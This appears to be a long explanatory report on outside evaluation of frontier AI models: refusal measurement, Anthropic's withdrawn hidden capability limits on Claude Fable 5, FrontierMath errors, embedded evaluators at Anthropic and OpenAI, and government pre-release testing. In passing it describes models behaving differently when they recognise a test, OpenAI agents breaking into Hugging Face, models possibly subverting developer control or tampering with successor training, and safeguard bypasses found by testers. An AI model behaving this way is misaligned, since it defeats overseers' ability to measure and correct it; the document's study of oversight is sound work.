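The right score depends on the reader. A business that enables the fallback needs the blended score, while one that doesn't needs a score that counts refusals as failures, on tasks like its own. A forecaster assessing the model's capability needs its score on the tasks it completed without the fallback, along with its rivals' scores on those same tasks, because the tasks it refused may be harder or easier than average.

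All four testers were also studying a product that Anthropic could change or withdraw. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 measured how often Fable refused harmless academic questions, and warned that Anthropic could adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model. Soon after the launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable, and for a while nobody could repeat the tests.

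LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reported that the next version still refused many harmless biology tasks, often after it had begun the analysis. On one of LatchBio's tests, changing only the software around the model raised the refusal rate from 16.8% to 49.3%.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable at first gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. A tester could at least count the refusals, but not these weakened answers.

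Anthropic's launch post listed three kinds of restricted topic and promised to tell users whenever Opus took over. A fourth kind appeared only in the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic wrote that the limits on this fourth kind would "not be visible to the user" and might work by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

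That share is tiny for ordinary use, but a test of AI research skills consists almost entirely of such requests. A tester would have recorded a low score and had no way to tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it. Policymakers and forecasters particularly want to measure this ability, because AI that speeds up AI research could make other advances arrive sooner. Any disappointing result on a related programming or machine-learning task might also have been due to deliberate suppression, since no one outside Anthropic knew exactly which requests the classifier would flag.

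Anthropic said it set the limits to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore them. It did not explain in that passage why the limits had to be secret. The essay suggests that secrecy makes them harder to defeat, since an attacker who sees each refusal can keep rewording the request until it works. But it also asks why, if this was the reason, Anthropic used visible refusals for hacking and biology, where the danger seems greater.

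Secrecy also made mistakes harder to correct, because users couldn't report false alarms they didn't know about. Anthropic had used complaints about visible refusals to make earlier classifiers more accurate.

Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually support Anthropic's safety work. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" (quoted in Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The day after the launch, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On its developer account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus and that API users would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and noted the change at the front.

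The new policy still withheld the model's best work on these topics, and Anthropic warned that the policy might flag more harmless requests at first. One reader of the essay was switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published paper, and commented that the work was so good that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. That reader could now report the mistake, and a tester could exclude the answer.

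Outsiders learned of the limits only because Anthropic disclosed them. No benchmark had detected them, and a benchmark probably could not have done so without an unrestricted version for comparison. Testers who rely on a public model should therefore read the system card for restrictions before they choose their tasks, and save a copy, since companies revise these documents.

### How much outside tests correct, and how soon

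Crouse dates Epoch's disappointing FrontierMath result for o3 to 18 April 2025. That was four months after OpenAI's claim, but only two days after OpenAI released the model to outsiders. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI published their Fable 5 results on launch day. Delays of months now mostly affect models that companies announce before releasing and tests that take a long time to run.

The 15-percentage-point o3 correction was unusually well known but not unique. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give an older example, in which Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on the knowledge test MMLU and outside researchers measured 65.22%. The Evaluation Cards study found many more differences between organisations' scores.

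Outside tests also confirm many company claims, though confirmations get less attention. Anthropic presented Fable 5 as the most capable model on sale, and Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both ranked it first. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, Epoch measured scores of 88% for Fable and about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In the cases here, outside testers more often revised the reported size of a lead, or the conditions under which it held, than found that the company had invented an ability.

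The testers also make mistakes. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a true rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the findings, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

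These errors made models look weaker than they were. If every faulty problem had a wrong official answer, a model that solved everything correctly would have scored only 58%. The actual maximum was probably somewhat higher, since not every error changes the answer, but GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% on the main set may still have been close to it.

Epoch's first result for o3, which embarrassed OpenAI, may have been too low. Epoch's current page on o3 appears to give it a score of 33% on the corrected problems, though some of the increase may come from a more generous setup rather than from correcting the errors. METR's results have also risen. Epoch's page on GPT-5 now lists the model's time horizon as 3 hours and 23 minutes, about 50% longer than METR first reported, presumably because METR revised its method.

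### Did the announced ability reach the public?

FrontierMath shows how quickly public models reached the level that OpenAI had announced for o3. Tiers 1–3 are the main set of problems, and Tier 4 is the hardest. Epoch ran all the tests in the table, which lists the models roughly in order of release. Scores on the original problems are not comparable with scores on the corrected ones.

| Model | Tiers 1–3, original | Tier 4, original | Tiers 1–3, corrected | Tier 4, corrected |
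|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 10% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 29% | – | – | 22% |
| GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 87% | 88% |

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, passed the 25% that o3 had not reached in Epoch's April test. It came out less than eight months after OpenAI's announcement and within four months of Epoch's result, so that result was not proof that OpenAI's claim was empty.

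The corrected Tier 4 is the clearest measure of later progress because GPT-5 and Fable 5 were tested on the same problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private, so the scores correspond to about 9 problems for GPT-5 and 36 for Fable 5 ten months later, a difference too large for luck to plausibly explain.

Mathematics may be a favourable example, because companies have little reason to withhold mathematical ability from customers. On hacking tasks, however, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its safeguards passed such requests to Opus. An outsider who tested Fable would have learned almost nothing about the hacking ability that Anthropic had announced for Mythos. When a company restricts an ability like this, the public model can lag behind the announcement for as long as the restriction lasts.

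### What an outside test can miss

A public model's score is usually a lower limit on what the company can do, because it may withhold stronger models or settings. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored about the same wherever the classifiers did not intervene, but only Anthropic and a few partners could check this.

A poor test setup also makes a model look weak, as ARC Prize's first test of GPT-5.6 Sol did. The Decoder quotes ARC Prize's François Chollet as saying there had been "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about the best way to test its models. Asking the developer for advice on settings is reasonable if the tester reports the results under both setups. Technical faults can also lower a score. Epoch explains in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that the API kept timing out on GPT-5.2 Pro, so its staff ran the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model scored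 31%, and an automated test that counted every timeout as a failure would have given a lower score.

Leaked questions can inflate a model's score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which researchers hid answer options in MMLU questions, and GPT-4 filled them in for 57% of the questions. This suggests that GPT-4 had seen the test during training.

Testers can look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on held-out questions with its scores on questions the company has had access to. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55% respectively, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no sign of a large leak but can't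 rule out a small one.

ARC Prize makes a similar comparison between its public and private ARC-AGI-3 games. It considers the public games harder, so models should score lower on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 points higher. ARC Prize accepts differences of up to 15 points, and different teams measured the two scores, so the gap is a reason to look more closely but isn't evidence of cheating.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

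### Proctored and shared tests

Wohnig and colleagues propose treating AI tests like university entrance exams, with secret questions, identical conditions and supervision. Their prototype, PeerBench, works in these steps:

1. A contributor writes a test with a program that grades it, and submits a hash so that nobody can change the test later.
2. The contributor runs the test on every registered model and keeps the answers.
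3. At least three reviewers, who see small samples of the test, rate its quality.
4. The test counts towards each model's score according to its rating and the contributor's record.
5. The platform retires the test and publishes everything, so that anyone can look for mistakes or favouritism.

In the full design, contributors and reviewers would also put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. This would make it much harder for a company to choose favourable tests or for a contributor to alter one after seeing the results. However, reviewers gain standing by agreeing with the final consensus, which could discourage them from pointing out a flaw that everyone else has missed.

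The design also has to trade fairness against speed. The fairest method is to test all models at the same time on questions that no one will use again. But companies then have to wait for the next exam, each exam needs new questions, and scores from different exams are hard to compare. PeerBench's prototype instead scores each model as soon as it arrives, at the risk that a company has already seen some of the questions when its previous model was tested.

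Wohnig and colleagues suggest that a neutral body such as NIST, the US standards agency, could host the exams and pay for them with modest entry fees and public money, but they give no budget. The $40,000 comparison cost $500 per model per benchmark. At that rate, testing ten models on ten benchmarks every month would cost about $600,000 a year in computing, if prices don't rise. Writing the questions could easily cost more than the computing. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, and Epoch still had to correct or remove 42% of it.

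A harder problem is that a sealed exam requires the company to hand over its model, or at least run it where others can watch. PeerBench's prototype sends questions to the company's own servers, as ordinary testers do. The prototype could not have solved ARC Prize's problem with Fable 5, because Anthropic would still have kept the questions for 30 days. Contracts that forbid storage are cheaper than a sealed exam and already exist, but the tester has to trust the company to honor them.

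Another solution is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. In September 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget, and a computer checks the result. Epoch can publish every question because there are no answers to leak. However, the benchmark needs new problems as people and models solve the old ones, and the method works only where a computer can check the answers. Tests of legal advice, medical judgement or management will still need secret questions and human graders.

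## Setting the terms for evaluators who work inside a company

People who test a public model can't see how the company trained it or which unreleased models its staff are using. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within the company with access close to an employee's. In August 2026, staff from METR, the nonprofit that measures the length of tasks models can complete, began an assessment inside Anthropic. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. How much the public learns from this work depends largely on the contracts.

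### Questions that need inside access

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger depends partly on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, records of its ordinary use may reveal this.

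Some models never reach the public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased system that Anthropic called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

An evaluator with access to the internal records can also look for tests that the company ran but left out of the system card.

These questions help to show how independent an evaluation is:

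- Who chose the evaluator, and can the company reject individual staff?
- Who pays, and do the company and the evaluator have other business together?
- What may the evaluator see, and who decides on requests for more?
- Who sets the questions?
- Who can remove facts from the report or delay it, and for what reasons?
- Can the evaluator tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters?
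- Can the company withdraw access or decline to renew it?

A reader should check the sixth point first, because without that right a report can look complete even if the company removed half the evidence.

### Earlier reviews

Companies used to have more formal control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One clause required assessors to submit publications to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". Another made the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor might have needed permission to tell readers about the approval clause. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results.

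The companies did not always use this control heavily. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies had to approve any non-public facts in METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that nothing else important to the report's conclusions had been removed, except where noted in the report.

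A reviewer could also change what a company published. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR then reviewed planned changes and said it expected Anthropic to make them in the public version.

On 1 September, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had given METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR had interviewed an employee and tested the model for ten business days. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR was not paid for the work.

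### From pledges to contracts

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

Anthropic soon named Faculty, a London firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that Anthropic was paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that a pooled fund or a government should pay for evaluations, but said neither kind of funding existed yet.

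*OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) described a letter in which outsiders set their own terms for embedding evaluators. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI safety.

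On 22 September OpenAI published principles for outside assessments but named no partners. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles gave the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them. The delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that is only embarrassing.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

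In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that, according to the sources, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by newer partners. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

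The replies confirm part of the account. Anthropic's reply fits poorly with the Mythos 5.1 summary, which Anthropic could still edit even though METR had worked with it before. The difference may be that the summary was for Anthropic's own system card.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic also supplied equipment and office space. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

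### What the evaluators agreed to

The table compares three of the agreements. The terms come mainly from METR's first embedded report, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
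| Question | How much does AI speed up Anthropic's research? | Do models try to subvert their developers' control, and would OpenAI notice? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company provides | Free use of models, equipment and office space, but no payment | Tools and computing | Computing, equipment and office space, but no payment |
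| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the evaluator disclose this? | Yes, including whether its findings depended on it | Yes, including how it affects the conclusions | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions matter, a clear improvement on OpenAI's older contracts. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Such models are a main reason for evaluators to work inside a company. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see those findings.

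OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and it decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

Apollo can publish what it learns in discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI block an accurate remark that Apollo can't establish independently. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

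Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two groups. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

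Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce likewise says its own part is "not comparable" to such access. Researchers also told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

None of these agreements gives an evaluator a lasting right to return. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, so the company could end access after an unwelcome report by not renewing them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

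### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took METR the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

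METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might have been less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

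The findings partly contradicted Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement would have been as consistent with 1.2 as it was with 1.97.

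The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about two. In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Under the policy, the threshold is met if progress has doubled and AI is a plausible cause. METR's central estimates meet both conditions. They would fall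 slightly short if AI alone had to account for the doubling, because AI's 80% share of an increase from 1 to 2 gives only 1.8. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to establish whether the threshold was met on either reading.

Readers can't settle it from the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

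A reporter could have summarised the result like this: "METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate." A headline without the second sentence would have made METR's judgement look like a public measurement.

### When the secret is also the evidence

AI companies have good reasons to protect what evaluators see. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to discover may fit in one sentence, and a rival who reads it can skip most of the failed experiments. Even an honest evaluator will still know the method when advising another company, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

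Secrecy can also serve safety. METR quotes Anthropic as saying its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a report warns that AI is progressing dangerously fast, publishing the methods behind that progress could make the danger worse. Some details could also help attackers. And without a right to redact, a company would probably show evaluators much less, so outsiders may learn more when an evaluator sees nearly everything and publishes only part of it.

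Evaluators already take precautions against leaks. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive work, only the researchers involved know which company's model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy reduces leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

A company's secrets are often the evidence an outsider needs. Reuters quoted a person familiar with past dealings who said that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. To judge whether AI is speeding up research, for example, an evaluator needs to know how much computing and staff time went into each advance, but a rival would like to know that too. So even a company with no wish to hide bad news may remove the facts that would let readers check the conclusion.

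A company could often publish a range instead of an exact figure, or release the exact figure a year later, when rivals have less use for it. It could also let a second evaluator, with no role in the first report, read the complete version and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer have to rely on a single team whose access depends on the company.

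### Lessons from auditors and bank examiners

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other industries and proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims, such as "training did not incentivize subversion". Financial auditors do something similar when they inspect confidential records and give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are accurate. But accounting rules also require the company to publish those accounts, whereas METR's readers got the opinion without most of the important numbers.

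Auditors have failed badly when they depended on their clients. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. A 2002 US law barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made them rotate the partner in charge every five years, and created a regulator to inspect their work. By that standard, Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks weak, since Accenture is both a major customer and a paid supplier. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict by refusing payment, though they still depend on the companies for access.

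An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that payment rules matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

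Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government employees who work inside large banks. Both have daily access, but METR lacks the examiners' legal powers. A bank can't refuse an examiner or redact the evidence, and its regulator can order it to change. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, though some governments and legislators want to make evaluation compulsory. But METR can publish its conclusions, while examiners normally have to keep theirs secret.

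Examiners may not use their legal powers. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, after seven months. She had secretly recorded meetings, and excerpts that journalists published in 2014 seemed to show colleagues reluctant to challenge the bank. Segarra claimed she was fired for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Long assignments inside one company can make examiners reluctant to challenge it, even without any payment. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which may reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

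Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix the known problems quickly enough. The findings were confidential, so depositors did not know about them. An AI evaluator who can publish a warning gives outsiders a chance to act on it, but only if the company's redactions leave it understandable.

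## What governments are told and what they can demand

Unlike bank examiners, most officials who want to understand a new AI model have no legal right to demand records. They learn about the model when the company briefs them, when a government body tests it with the company's consent, or when a law requires the company to disclose information.

| Channel | What officials learn | Who else may see it | If the company misstates something |
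|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | What the company chooses to present, often before release | Usually nobody outside the meeting | Knowingly lying to a US federal agency about something important can be a crime, but leaving out bad news usually isn't |
| Voluntary testing | How the model did on the government's own tasks | The public, if the testing body publishes | The tests may expose it, but the testers can't fine anyone |
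| Legal duty | Whatever the law lists | The public for some documents, only the regulator for others | Fines |

### A briefing that changed a release

In June 2026, OpenAI told the US government what its unreleased GPT-5.6 models could do. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's account that it "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" and then limited the launch at the government's request. From 26 June, only a small group of partners could use the models, and OpenAI had told the government who those partners were.

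Sam Altman had told staff two days earlier that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The government's request to slow the release came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The briefing mattered, because officials could hardly have restricted a model they knew nothing about. But the public never learned what OpenAI showed them, so outsiders can't judge whether the 12-day restriction was prudent. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". Companies have a reason to hold back information in future briefings if being frank can cost them 12 days of sales.

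Legislators get private briefings too. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on cyber threats from their new models. Staff in these briefings depend on the company for both the facts and the interpretation of them. They can ask for the figures in writing, bring their own specialist, and find and call outside testers who have used the same model.

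### The British and American testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, whether their safeguards withstand determined attackers, and whether the models try to escape human control. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies provide access voluntarily, often before release, and this allowed AISI to test Claude Mythos Preview when the public could not use it.

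AISI names the models in some of its published results but not in others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two unnamed models released six months apart. AISI's experts took about ten minutes to get around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get around the second's. The comparison showed that safeguards could improve a great deal, but readers could not tell which company's had improved.

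Government test results also apply only to the version tested, so it helps to check which version that was. Transformer reported that when AISI published further results for GPT-5.5, AISI staff member James Aung noted that it had not tested GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version OpenAI was about to give selected defenders. The published scores may therefore have greatly understated the hacking ability of OpenAI's models.

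The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It also works through voluntary agreements and focuses on threats to national security. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Someone who combined them with another attack could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but it found the flaws in the released version, so the early access did not protect the first users.

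CAISI also published comparisons of Chinese and American models. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd credited CAISI with exposing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so that businesses could avoid them. He wrote because CAISI had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible.

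*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the center had still not resumed publication in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent director. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the center will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others expect the White House connection to bring it more influence and money. Outsiders cannot tell who is right while the center publishes nothing.

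### The American framework of 2026

An order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Seventeen months later, after the announcement of Mythos, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, works in three steps:

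1. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water.

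News reports often describe the government's early access as starting 30 days before public release. The executive order counts back from the release to trusted partners, which can come before the public release, so officials may have a model for well over a month before the public can buy it. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

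The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied overseeing AI models at all, saying such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Ten days after the signing, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to prevent any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, models that were on sale or in limited use. *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because many of its customers and employees are foreign. The models returned on 1 July.

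The government's stated concern was that foreigners could get versions with the safeguards disabled. Anthropic replied that officials had exaggerated some narrow, known weaknesses. Several experts doubted that any company could meet the administration's demand for safeguards nobody can bypass. Neither side published enough evidence for an outsider to decide whether these weaknesses justified a shutdown.

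The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls the result "de facto licensing". The phrase fits what happened in June. OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request, but refusing would have been very risky because the government had shut down its rival's models two weeks earlier. In the spring, the White House had also asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer, officials worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

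### How the government came to know more than the public

The administration finished the detailed framework on schedule, around 1 August, and kept it secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a meeting on 4 August. Researchers, allied governments and uninvited companies still did not know the details after the meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

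Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often opposes the administration, requested the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) claims that the framework has no legal authority. This goes further than the evidence, because the government has not published its reasoning and a voluntary programme may not need its own law, though a compulsory one would.

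On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index the government had to provide. The records were the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft order with discussion of legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access. The government cited national security for withholding the framework and said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

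The first of the 28 messages in the index is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were clearing customers five weeks before they finished writing the framework.

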